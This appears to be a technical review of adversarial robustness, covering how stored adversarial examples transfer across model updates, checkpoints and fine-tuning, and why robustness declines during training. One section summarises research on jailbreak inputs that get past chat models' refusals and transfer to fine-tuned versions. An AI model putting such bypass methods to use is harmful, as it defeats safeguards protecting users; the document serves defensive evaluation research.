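If the new version misclassifies a stored adversarial example, it is vulnerable at that input, and no further attack is needed to show it. If it classifies the example correctly, the developer has ruled out only one of the vast number of points an attacker could try. The share of test inputs on which the stored examples succeed is therefore a lower bound on the new version's error rate under attack, which could be much higher.

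The inequality applies to the best possible fresh attack, but a real attack is a search and can miss an alteration that the developer has already stored. The developer can fix this by using the stored alterations as extra starting points for the fresh attack and keeping the worst result for each input. The combined attack is then at least as strong as the stored set.

A fall in the success rate of a stored set of adversarial examples is weak evidence that an update made the model more robust. Developers keep only the examples that fooled the old version, so the success rate starts at 100% and cannot rise. An update that moves the model's weak points without removing any will lower it. The set also has no examples for inputs on which the old version resisted every attack, so it can't reveal new weaknesses there.

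In the paired example from the previous section, 60 of the 500 inputs that were vulnerable before the update gained protection, so at least 60 of the 500 stored examples must fail against the new version. The set's success rate therefore falls from 100% to 88% or less, while the true error rate under attack falls only from 50% to 48%, because 40 other inputs lost protection. Developers can reduce this bias by also keeping the best failed alteration for each input that the old version resisted, since a near miss against one version may succeed against the next.

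### Which stored examples weaken

The one-step formula predicts that a stored example will weaken if its parameter gradient aligns with the training batch's gradient, and strengthen if the two point in opposite directions. A developer can compute one gradient per stored example and rank all the examples before taking the step.

Two examples that are equally effective against the old version can therefore change in opposite ways, so whether the developer sees an improvement or a decline depends on which one was saved. In the earlier logistic example, the benign step weakened the attack that changed only the strong feature but strengthened the one that also lowered every weak feature. The first altered input still has the same weak features as the training example, so the step helps the model classify it. In the second, all the weak features have the wrong sign, so the step makes the model's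 answer worse.

Whether an example stops working also depends on how far past the decision boundary it lies. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the boundary, so a tiny fall in the loss can restore the correct answer. An attack that uses the whole radius to raise the loss usually ends up further past the boundary. Mamede and colleagues' results on separately trained deepfake detectors fit this explanation. Of the two attacks they compared, the one that transferred better required its examples to pass the boundary by a fixed margin and to keep working under small rotations, shifts and noise. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the margin may be only part of the reason.

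### Checkpoints from the same run

The best measurements of how long adversarial examples keep working come from attempts to speed up adversarial training, which spends most of its running time generating attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues timed a CIFAR-10 run in which attacks took 1,813 of 2,027 minutes. They asked whether a trainer could reuse the attacks from one epoch (a full pass over the training data) in the next.

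They adversarially trained a target model and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, at the end of each of the three preceding epochs. They made adversarial examples on each checkpoint and tested them on the target. For comparison, they also tested the target on adversarial examples made on three other models, trained with the same method but different random seeds. They used both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

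Error-rate transferability compares the number of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies with the number misclassified by the source, the model they were made for. Loss transferability compares the two models' losses on those examples. A value of 1 means that the examples are as strong on the target as on the source. (The paper's definitions divide the source's figure by the target's, but its interpretation of higher values as better transfer is correct only if the target's figure is divided by the source's.) By both measures, all three preceding checkpoints scored above 0.93, higher than the separately seeded models.

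The error-rate measure slightly overstates how well old adversarial examples still work, because it also counts images that both models get wrong without any attack. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 models had an error rate of 12.5% on clean images and 53% under attack. If the source model had those rates and the target made the same errors on clean images, excluding those errors would lower a ratio of 0.93 to about 0.91, so nearly all the attack's strength would still survive. This is also a fairly hard test, since adversarial training teaches the model to resist this kind of attack. A benign run that moves the parameters equally far doesn't train that resistance, so one would expect at least as many examples to survive it.

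Zheng, Zhang and colleagues then carried each image's alteration forward from one epoch to the next, adding one attack step each time. After 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, this raised the loss as much as a 12-step attack that started from the clean image. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched a 35-step attack. Training this way on CIFAR-10 took about 2 hours instead of 33 and gave comparable robustness. This is good evidence that stored alterations are useful starting points for a fresh attack when testing an update.

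Trainers often crop or shift images at random, so an alteration computed for one crop doesn't line up with the pixels of the next. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues therefore reversed each shift before saving the alteration. Stored test sets can have the same problem. If a model update also changes how the software crops or resizes images, stored examples may fail even though the weights are no more robust.

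### Early checkpoints and late ones

Adversarial examples made much earlier in a training run can be nearly useless against the later model. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, adversarially trained a large image classifier on CIFAR-10. They then tested the finished model on adversarial images made against its earlier checkpoints, using 10 attack steps and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 for every checkpoint.

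The finished model classified adversarial images from the initial epochs about as well as clean ones. Adversarial images became more effective as the parameters approached their final values, and their effectiveness rose sharply when the trainers first lowered the learning rate. A new attack on the finished model, with the same radius and number of steps, reduced its accuracy much further than the early images did. A developer who had kept only the early images for testing would have wrongly concluded that the model was almost immune.

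Gupta and colleagues also replaced the early part of adversarial training with ordinary training. Training was up to 2.5 times faster, and accuracy on clean and attacked images was comparable or better. Training on the early adversarial examples had evidently done little to prepare the model for the attacks at the end.

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) reports that the adversarial directions of two networks with independent random starting weights began to align after the first few training steps, before either network's accuracy had started to improve. This may seem to conflict with the point above, but BenShmuel compared the two networks with each other after each training step, not an early network with a finished one. Directions can also begin to align long before the alignment is strong enough to fool a well-trained model.

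The one-step formula helps explain why neighbouring checkpoints behave so differently from distant ones. The parameter gradient at a stored example stays roughly the same over a short stretch of training, so the small changes in loss add up. The gradient changes as training continues, and the model may come to rely on different features from those the attack exploited, which a calculation at the starting point can't predict.

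The number of epochs is a poor measure of how far apart two checkpoints are, because the distance also depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose a trainer divides the learning rate by ten and the gradients stay the same size. It then takes ten epochs to move the parameters as far as one epoch did before, if all the steps point the same way. If the steps point in random directions, it takes about a hundred, because the distance then grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Gupta and colleagues similarly explain their sharp jump by noting that the parameters changed little after the learning rate fell. A long fine-tuning run with a small learning rate may therefore leave more stored examples working than its length suggests.

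### Why transfer peaks when the learning rate drops

A developer may also need to use stored adversarial examples on a model retrained from scratch. In that case, the final version of the old model isn't necessarily the best one for generating them.

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained two copies of ResNet18 separately and attacked every third epoch of one with adversarial examples from every third epoch of the other. Examples from epochs 20 to 40 worked best against almost every stage of the other network. In a test against fully trained targets, examples from the best intermediate epoch reduced a separately trained ResNet18's accuracy to 2.2%, while examples from the fully trained source reduced it to 22.4%.

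Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, traced this effect to the learning rate. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100, and tested its adversarial examples on ten separately trained models. For every target, the best examples came from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first drop. At a radius of 4/255, these examples succeeded 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for examples from the end of training. The difference was smaller on ImageNet (20.0% against 17.8%).

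To check that the learning rate was responsible, Gubri and colleagues used a single drop in the rate and moved it to epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak in transfer moved with the drop each time, though the peak was smaller at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate, there was no peak.

An earlier explanation was that networks first learn features that resist small alterations and later learn brittle ones. Gubri and colleagues tested this by training networks on modified datasets that contained mostly one kind of feature or the other. Transfer rose and fell in the same way for both, which counts against the explanation. They instead explain the pattern by sharpness, which they measured with the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the parameter Hessian. Both fell abruptly when the learning rate dropped, just as transfer peaked, and sharpness then rose slowly while transfer declined. Training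 the source network with a method that avoids sharp regions raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 85.5% but took about twice the computation.

This result doesn't make sharpness a good measure of robustness, because it relates the sharpness of the *source* model to how well that model's adversarial examples work on other models. The experiments also don't measure how many examples keep working as a single run continues, because the target models were trained separately. Within one run, a later checkpoint has the advantage of being closer to the final model, which probably explains why Gupta and colleagues saw no decline after the learning rate dropped.

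Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less between networks with different random starting weights when the networks were larger or had been trained against a stronger attack. Fewer stored examples should therefore work after a developer replaces a small model with a large one, but the developer can't tell from the stored examples alone how much of that decline comes from real robustness.

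### From a pre-trained image model to its fine-tuned versions

Many developers start from a public pre-trained model, and an attacker can download the same one. Attacks on it can reasonably be expected to survive fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights and usually shares its architecture and pre-training. Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that were otherwise matched. With one attack, sharing the exact architecture raised transfer by 22 percentage points. With the other, shared pre-training raised it by 21 points and shared training data by 19.

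A pre-trained image encoder often outputs a list of features instead of a class, so an attacker who doesn't know the later task tries to distort the features. The success rates below are for attacks designed to survive fine-tuning. Ordinary stored examples, which only had to change one label, may succeed less often.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tested three attacks on vision transformers, a common type of image model. They used three pre-training methods and ten later tasks, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 10/255. Some models were fully fine-tuned, which updates all the weights. Others used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, or AdaptFormer, which trains small added modules. The table gives average success rates.

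| Attack made on the pre-trained model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream Transfer Attack (the paper's own) | 93.1% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| An older attack, also tailored to each image | 82.5% | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| One fixed pattern for all images | 50.7% | 63.2% | 66.5% |

All three attacks worked better when the original weights stayed frozen, presumably because the features changed less. Survival rates differ more between attacks than between fine-tuning methods, so a low rate may only mean that the stored examples were weak. The rates are also somewhat too high because they include errors on test images that the model would have misclassified without the attack.

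Some results differ greatly from the averages. On photographs of house numbers, adversarial examples from one pre-trained model succeeded 37% of the time after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. Full fine-tuning may have changed the features a great deal because house numbers look quite unlike the photographs used in pre-training. But for a model with a different kind of pre-training, the order on the same task was reversed, with 90% after full fine-tuning, 82% after LoRA and 77% after AdaptFormer. Freezing the original weights, as LoRA and AdaptFormer do, therefore doesn't always preserve more of the old weaknesses.

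When the pre-trained model had been adversarially trained, success rates for transferred examples fell below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. A new attack on the fine-tuned models could succeed more often.

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why some examples stop working. In a two-dimensional plot of the pre-trained encoder's features, examples from an older attack had left their original class. Fine-tuning then moved the class boundaries, and the model classified the examples correctly again. The paper's own attack pushes examples much further from their original class, and it remained effective after full fine-tuning on four datasets. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence about a space with hundreds of dimensions, but the explanation agrees with the earlier point about examples that barely cross the boundary.

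Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, where the attack had to make the fine-tuned model give each altered image the same label as an image the attacker chose. They prepared the attack on the original encoder, then fine-tuned the encoder together with a new classifier. The average success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 84% to 100% across six encoders.

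On five of the six encoders tested, the attack succeeded almost as often after fine-tuning as it did when the encoder was frozen. On the sixth, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 84% on average, and to 71% when the attacker had prepared the attack with a different set of images. The test left out four of the paper's ten encoders, including the two on which the attack had been least effective even without fine-tuning, so the results may overstate the attack's success. Lei, Yang and colleagues argue that the attack still works because fine-tuning barely changes the encoder's parameters. That is plausible, but a better test would vary how much the parameters change.

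Defences against these attacks raise the same problem of interpretation. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* by Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), one earlier defence raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but cut clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. To avoid this loss, their own method combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with one trained only on clean images. They assume that the attacker makes adversarial examples on the public encoder. Resistance to such an attacker is useful, but it doesn't show how well the finished system would resist a direct attack.

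### Fine-tuned language models

Language models show a larger difference between stored and fresh attacks. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight publicly available chat models on five harmless datasets, covering general instructions, programming and mathematics. Using 100 harmful requests, they measured how often inputs that got past a base model's refusals also got past those of its fine-tuned versions.

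With one standard attack method, inputs made on the base model succeeded on both the base model and the fine-tuned version in 9% to 40% of cases, depending on the model family. When the same attack was run directly on the fine-tuned version, it succeeded in 30% to 70% of cases. The averages over the eight families were 22% for the old inputs and 50% for fresh ones, so a developer who re-ran only the old inputs would have missed more than half of the failures that a fresh attack of the same kind could find.

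These percentages are shares of all the inputs tried, including those that never worked on the base model. Among inputs that worked on the base model, the share that still worked after the update must be at least as high, and is probably a good deal higher. Inputs made against a model's own ancestor also transferred to it better than inputs made against an unrelated model.

A method designed for transfer did much better, succeeding in 63% to 89% of cases without any access to the fine-tuned model. In every family, it succeeded more often than the standard method run directly on the fine-tuned model. The inequality between stored and fresh attacks still holds, because it concerns the best possible fresh attack, and the standard method was clearly far from that. Searches are less reliable for text than for images, so developers have even more reason to run both tests on text.

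Tan and colleagues also used the stronger method on versions of the models that had been updated in other ways. Success rates after LoRA were 0 to 4 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Storing the weights at lower precision changed the rates by at most 6 points. Further training on human preferences lowered them by 5 to 13 points. With only 100 requests per model, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but preference training lowered the rate for all eight models.

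Their proposed defence shows how easily a test on stored adversarial examples can mislead. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's internal weights without changing its outputs. After fine-tuning, the transferred inputs succeeded much less often, for example 18% of the time instead of 70% in one model family. Every old input must work equally well on the original and rearranged base models, so the protection can only appear during fine-tuning, which takes a different path after the rearrangement. This defence may stop an attacker who has only the public model, but it gives no reason to think that the fine-tuned model would resist a fresh attack any better.

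### Reading the two tests together

A developer should compare the results of the stored test and the fresh attack on each input, using the same radius or rules for both. The comparison should leave out inputs that the new version gets wrong without an attack.

A stored example that works where the fresh attack fails is the most informative result, because it proves that the fresh attack missed a working adversarial example. This happened with the rescaled image networks described in the section on sharpness.

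| Stored example | Fresh attack | What it means for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The input is vulnerable, and the update did not remove the old weakness. Only fresh attacks on both versions can show whether the model as a whole became easier to attack. |
| Fails | Works | The input is still vulnerable, but to a different alteration. The failure of the stored example is not evidence of better security. |
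| Works | Fails | The input is vulnerable and the fresh attack is too weak. Likely causes are gradient masking, overconfidence or too few steps. The developer should fix the attack and repeat it on every input. |
| Fails | Fails | The input may be robust. The evidence is only as good as the fresh attack, so the developer should try other attacks, including one that needs no gradients. |

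## How robustness changes while a model is trained from scratch

Robustness can fall late in ordinary training even while test accuracy improves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured this in networks with eight convolutional layers, using CIFAR-10 images, which they enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one brightness level.

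With little or no adversarial training, the error rate on clean test images fell throughout the run. The *loss* on those images stopped falling after 40 to 50 epochs and then rose steeply, and the error rate under attack rose with it. (The paper's introduction places the turning point at the lowest training loss, but its learning curves show the training loss still falling and the test loss turning.)

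Test loss can rise while the error rate falls, because the network grows more confident in its remaining mistakes. But confidence alone doesn't explain the rise in errors under attack, because overconfidence usually makes gradient attacks weaker.

After about 50 epochs, the average size of the input gradients fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A developer who measured them only on the training images would have concluded that the network was becoming more robust. On test images, the gradients also grew with the square root of the number of input values, so doubling an image's width and height roughly doubled them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that gradients scale this way in networks with random starting weights, and they conjecture that trained networks tend to return to this behavior away from their training data.

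Stopping at the lowest test loss gave less vulnerable networks but gave up the last few points of clean accuracy.

### Weak features over a long run

One plausible cause is that long training keeps adding weight to features that only weakly predict the label. The earlier logistic example, with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, shows this effect if the benign steps continue at the same learning rate.

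| Benign steps | Clean loss | Smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.22 |

Every step adds a multiple of the input $x$ to the weights, so the weights turn towards $x$. In the limit where they align with $x$, changing every feature by 0.18 is enough to flip the answer. The smallest $\ell_2$ change that flips the answer, however, grows from 1 to about 1.41. Spreading the weight over many features therefore helps against an attacker who can make only a limited total change, but hurts against one who can change every feature a little.

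More generally, if a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction, which puts the decision boundary as far as possible in $\ell_2$ distance from the nearest training input. Many other directions also classify the data correctly, and gradient descent's tendency towards this one is an example of implicit bias.

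Adversarial training changes the direction that the weights approach. Feng and Paudice (2026) prove in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* that for logistic regression under $\ell_\infty$ attack, gradient descent with any constant learning rate turns the weights towards the direction with the largest *worst-case* margin. They assume that a linear classifier can separate the data even under attack.

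In one example, the inputs $(1/2, 1/4)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ have the same label, and the attack radius is $1/4$. Ordinary training approaches weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Adversarial training approaches 1 to 0, dropping the second feature because the attacker can reduce it to zero in the first input. At these limits, the smallest change that flips the model's answer on either input is about 0.42 for ordinary training and 0.5 for adversarial training.

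Convergence is very slow. The distance between the two directions, each scaled to length 1, shrinks roughly like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ with the number of steps $t$. That expression is still about 0.19 after a million steps, while the ordinary maximum-margin direction is only 0.46 away from the robust one.

### Fragile networks where robust ones exist

The maximum-margin direction is the best choice against $\ell_2$ attacks for a linear model, but it may not be for a ReLU network. In a ReLU network, gradient descent tends towards a large margin relative to the size of the parameters, and a network with small parameters can still have a decision boundary close to the training examples.

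Suppose there are 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100, all perpendicular to one another, with 50 in each class. Two networks with one hidden layer both output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on every training input:

- The *shared* network has two hidden units. One responds to the sum of the positive inputs and the other to the sum of the negative inputs, each divided by 10,000. The output is the first response minus the second.
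- The *separate* network has one hidden unit for each training input $x_i$. The unit computes $\max(0,\, 2x_i^\top x/10{,}000 - 1)$, so it responds only to inputs that are similar enough to $x_i$.

An $\ell_2$ change of length 10 can bring a training input to the shared network's decision boundary. For the separate network, the change must have length at least 50, because under any shorter change the correct unit stays active and all the others stay at zero. But half the sum of the squared parameters is about 0.14 for the shared network and about 100 for the separate one, once the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. A training method that favours small parameters is therefore biased towards the shared network, even though an attack on it can be five times smaller.

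Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved a general version in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). For $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, they showed that a change of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ is enough to fool the trained network. The same change, added or subtracted according to the class, works on every training input. Yet other networks can fit the same data and resist changes of length proportional to $\sqrt d$.

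The proof assumes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on a logistic or exponential loss by gradient descent with infinitely small steps until the network reaches its limiting direction. It also assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, that there are not too many of them relative to their dimension, and that neither class is tiny.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to new inputs in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. They assume the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. Under that assumption, the trained network classifies new data well, even if it has far more parameters than training examples, but small changes to the input still fool it.

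Good accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show that training has found a robust network, even where one exists. Both proofs describe only where training ends up, so they don't show that robustness falls from one epoch to the next. Photographs also aren't nearly perpendicular to one another, and practical networks have many layers. I would treat the theorems as evidence that implicit bias *can* cause fragility, but not as an explanation of the curves that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured.

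### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that robustness keeps improving. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against projected gradient descent attacks and measured robust accuracy throughout each run. On CIFAR-10, they divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though robust loss on the training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting.

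The same pattern appeared on other datasets and in both norms. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
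| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result comes from further training of a publicly released model, and its robust accuracy still varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that robustness fell.

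Robust accuracy still declined when Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate more gradually, though the curves were smoother. The decline therefore doesn't require a sudden drop in the rate, even though the timing suggests that the drop causes it. Every gradual schedule also reached a lower peak than the sudden drop did, so the sudden drop produces the best model of the run as well as starting the decline.

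Wider networks reached higher robust accuracy at their best checkpoints, but at every width, robust accuracy was much lower at the last checkpoint than at the best one. This suggests that an overly large network alone doesn't explain the drop.

### What early stopping buys

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. With a ResNet-18, this checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images themselves. Attacking the held-out images once per epoch with the training attack adds only about 2% to the computation used to generate attacks.

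None of the other remedies did better on its own by the end of training. Cutout, which hides a square patch of each image, reached 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 50.9%. Penalties on the size of the weights reached 47.0% at best, and were either too weak to stop the decline or so strong that the network fitted the data poorly.

Extra data did help when Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Final robust accuracy averaged 52.9% and swung by several points from epoch to epoch, but the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. The latter figure is slightly optimistic because they chose that checkpoint by its performance on the test images.

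Early stopping also changes how researchers should interpret earlier progress in the field. TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust errors, had seemed substantially better than ordinary adversarial training, but its reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10 came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped early and tested with the same architecture and attack, reached 57.7%. Differences in stopping time can therefore be mistaken for differences between training methods, or between two updates that a developer is comparing.

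### Catastrophic overfitting

Attacking every training image with ten gradient steps requires a lot of compute, so many developers have tried training against the fast gradient sign method, which uses only one. Training this way can fail much more abruptly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under projected gradient descent fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

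A developer who monitored only the training attack would have seen what looked like a sudden, large gain in robustness. The network now did well on the points the single-step attack produced, but other points within the same radius fooled it every time.

A single step finds the worst $\ell_\infty$ alteration if the input gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how far the gradient's direction changes within the region, using what they call gradient alignment:

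$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\eta$ is a random alteration, with each entry drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. An alignment of 1 means the two gradients always point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular on average. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Before the collapse, the average loss under the multi-step attack had never been more than 5% higher than under the single-step attack, so the single-step attack had been a good substitute that took less computation.

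The failure occurred even in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, where one filter became an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters that were responsible in deep networks.

### Random starting points and the GradAlign penalty

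Earlier researchers had found that starting the single step from a random point made the collapse less likely, and thought this was because it made the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting a ten-step attack to the corners of the allowed region, where every pixel changes by exactly $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without the restriction, so variety wasn't necessary.

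A simpler explanation for why random starts help is that they shorten the average alteration. At a radius of 8/255, they reduce it to the length of a plain single-step attack of size 7/255, and the linear approximation behind the attack is more accurate over shorter distances. Training with the plain 7/255 attack and early stopping gave 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. The full 8/255 step gave 36.4%.

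Random starts raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Two-step training and another fast method also failed, at larger radii.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so the network can't lower it just by becoming more confident, which shrinks the gradients. Minimising the penalty requires double backpropagation, so training takes about three times as long as with the plain single-step attack.

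On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse at every radius up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. It also narrowed the gap to ten-step training. These results are stronger evidence than the matching curves alone, because keeping the gradients aligned prevented the collapse. They don't show why gradients lose alignment in a deep network.

Early stopping works less well here than it does for robust overfitting. At a radius of 16/255, single-step training with random starts and early stopping reached 22.2% robust accuracy, while ten-step training reached 30.7%. Stopping before the collapse often leaves clean accuracy considerably lower too, because the network hasn't finished learning the task.

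Results on ImageNet were less clear. Single-step training didn't collapse at radii of 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had no collapse to prevent. At 6/255, the version with random starts collapsed after three epochs but the plain version did not, the reverse of what happened on the smaller datasets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with enough random seeds to tell whether this reversal was due to chance.

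The two kinds of overfitting need different checks:

| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training attack | One step or many | One step or a few |
| Speed | A gradual decline over many epochs | A collapse within about an epoch |
| Test accuracy under the training attack | Falls | Jumps |
| How to detect it | Attack held-out images as well as training images | Compare a single-step attack with a multi-step one |
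| What helped most | Early stopping, especially with extra data | Keeping input gradients aligned, or using more attack steps |

GradAlign didn't remove robust overfitting. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with it for more than 30 epochs, robust accuracy on test images declined slightly but did not collapse, even after 200 epochs. This is good evidence that robust overfitting and collapse have different causes.

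### Xu and Zhang's account of robust overfitting

Xu and Zhang try to explain why the decline follows the drop in the learning rate. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with almost the same schedule as Rice and colleagues and estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the parameter Hessian after each epoch. They used the loss on adversarial examples for adversarial training and the loss on clean examples for ordinary training.

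The eigenvalues stayed small until the first drop in the learning rate, then rose steadily. The largest ones grew about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150. The variance of the gradient between batches along the same directions roughly doubled. Robust loss fell on the training images and rose on the test images. In ordinary training, the eigenvalues also grew after the first drop, but fell almost to zero after the second.

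Part of the explanation is a standard stability condition. Gradient descent with momentum $\kappa$ and learning rate $\eta$ is stable along a direction only if the curvature $\lambda$ there satisfies

$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

With $\kappa = 0.9$, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01. A high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions, and lowering it relaxes that restriction. Curvature can therefore rise after the learning rate drops, but the higher limit doesn't explain why it does.

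To supply one, Xu and Zhang approximate the attacked loss for small $\ell_2$ attacks as the clean loss plus $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. Differentiating twice with respect to the parameters gives

$$\nabla_\theta^2 L \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\,M^\top M \;+\; R$$

The middle term adds $\varepsilon\|Mv\|^2/\|\nabla_x L\|_2$ to the curvature along a parameter direction $v$. This amount is never negative, and it grows as the input gradient shrinks, which adversarial training is meant to make happen. Xu and Zhang treat the remainder $R$ as negligible and conclude that reaching a low adversarial loss requires large eigenvalues.

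The argument has three weaknesses. First, $R$ contains a correction that isn't always negligible. With it included, the middle term becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\,M^\top (I - uu^\top) M$$

where $u$ is the direction of the input gradient, as before. Late in training, as noted earlier, Xu and Zhang keep only the part $L''(f)\,\nabla_x f\,(\nabla_\theta f)^\top$ of $M$. In a model with a single output, $\nabla_x f$ points along $u$ or exactly opposite to it, so the correction cancels that part completely. With several classes the cancellation is usually only partial. Curvature may still come from the rest of $R$, which contains third derivatives, but the proof doesn't analyse those.

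Second, their main experiments use $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for which the corresponding term is zero unless some entry of the input gradient is exactly zero. Such entries create kinks in the attacked loss. The formula omits these kinks, but they could add up over a dataset, like the ReLU jumps that $M$ misses.

The third problem is that Xu and Zhang's measurements can't include the $M^\top M$ term. This term exists only because the best attack changes as the parameters move, but they, like most researchers, hold the adversarial examples fixed when they estimate the Hessian. The measured rise in curvature is real, but it must have another cause.

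### From rising curvature to falling robustness

Xu and Zhang link curvature to robustness through a bound on the expected adversarial loss on new data. They treat the parameters late in training as a random cloud around an average position, because each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. One term in the bound is half the sum, over all directions, of the curvature times the variance of the cloud. If training has settled down, the contribution of one direction before halving is

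$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta\,\gamma}{(1-\kappa)\left(2 - \dfrac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the variance of the batch gradients in that direction. Dividing $\eta$ by ten cuts this term to a tenth or less, which matches the jump in robust accuracy just after the drop. As $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ then grow, the term rises again, and robust accuracy declines.

The timing fits, but the size of the effect is less convincing. Doubling $\gamma$ doubles the term, which offsets only a small part of a tenfold cut. A fourfold rise in $\lambda$ adds much more only if the curvature is already close to the stability limit. Xu and Zhang don't present these estimates as calibrated values of the full bound.

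In Xu and Zhang's experiments with batch size, larger batches reduced $\gamma$ by orders of magnitude and barely changed the curvature, so this term should have shrunk. Yet robust accuracy declined *more* late in training. They attribute the larger decline to a different term in the bound, which penalises a very narrow cloud of parameters. In the main experiment, however, this penalty stayed roughly constant within each stage of training, and they gave it little part in the decline. Their explanation is harder to test if it can rely on different terms in different experiments.

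The measured pattern also appeared with a larger network, with TRADES, and with other datasets and schedules. Larger attack radii gave both higher curvature and worse robustness on test data. These are still correlations between quantities that change together during training.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

An experiment that holds curvature down is a better test, and adversarial weight perturbation comes close to one. At each training step, the trainer does the following:

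1. Attack the training inputs as usual.
2. Shift the weights slightly, within a set limit, in a direction that raises the attacked loss.
3. Compute the parameter gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply the gradient to the original weights.

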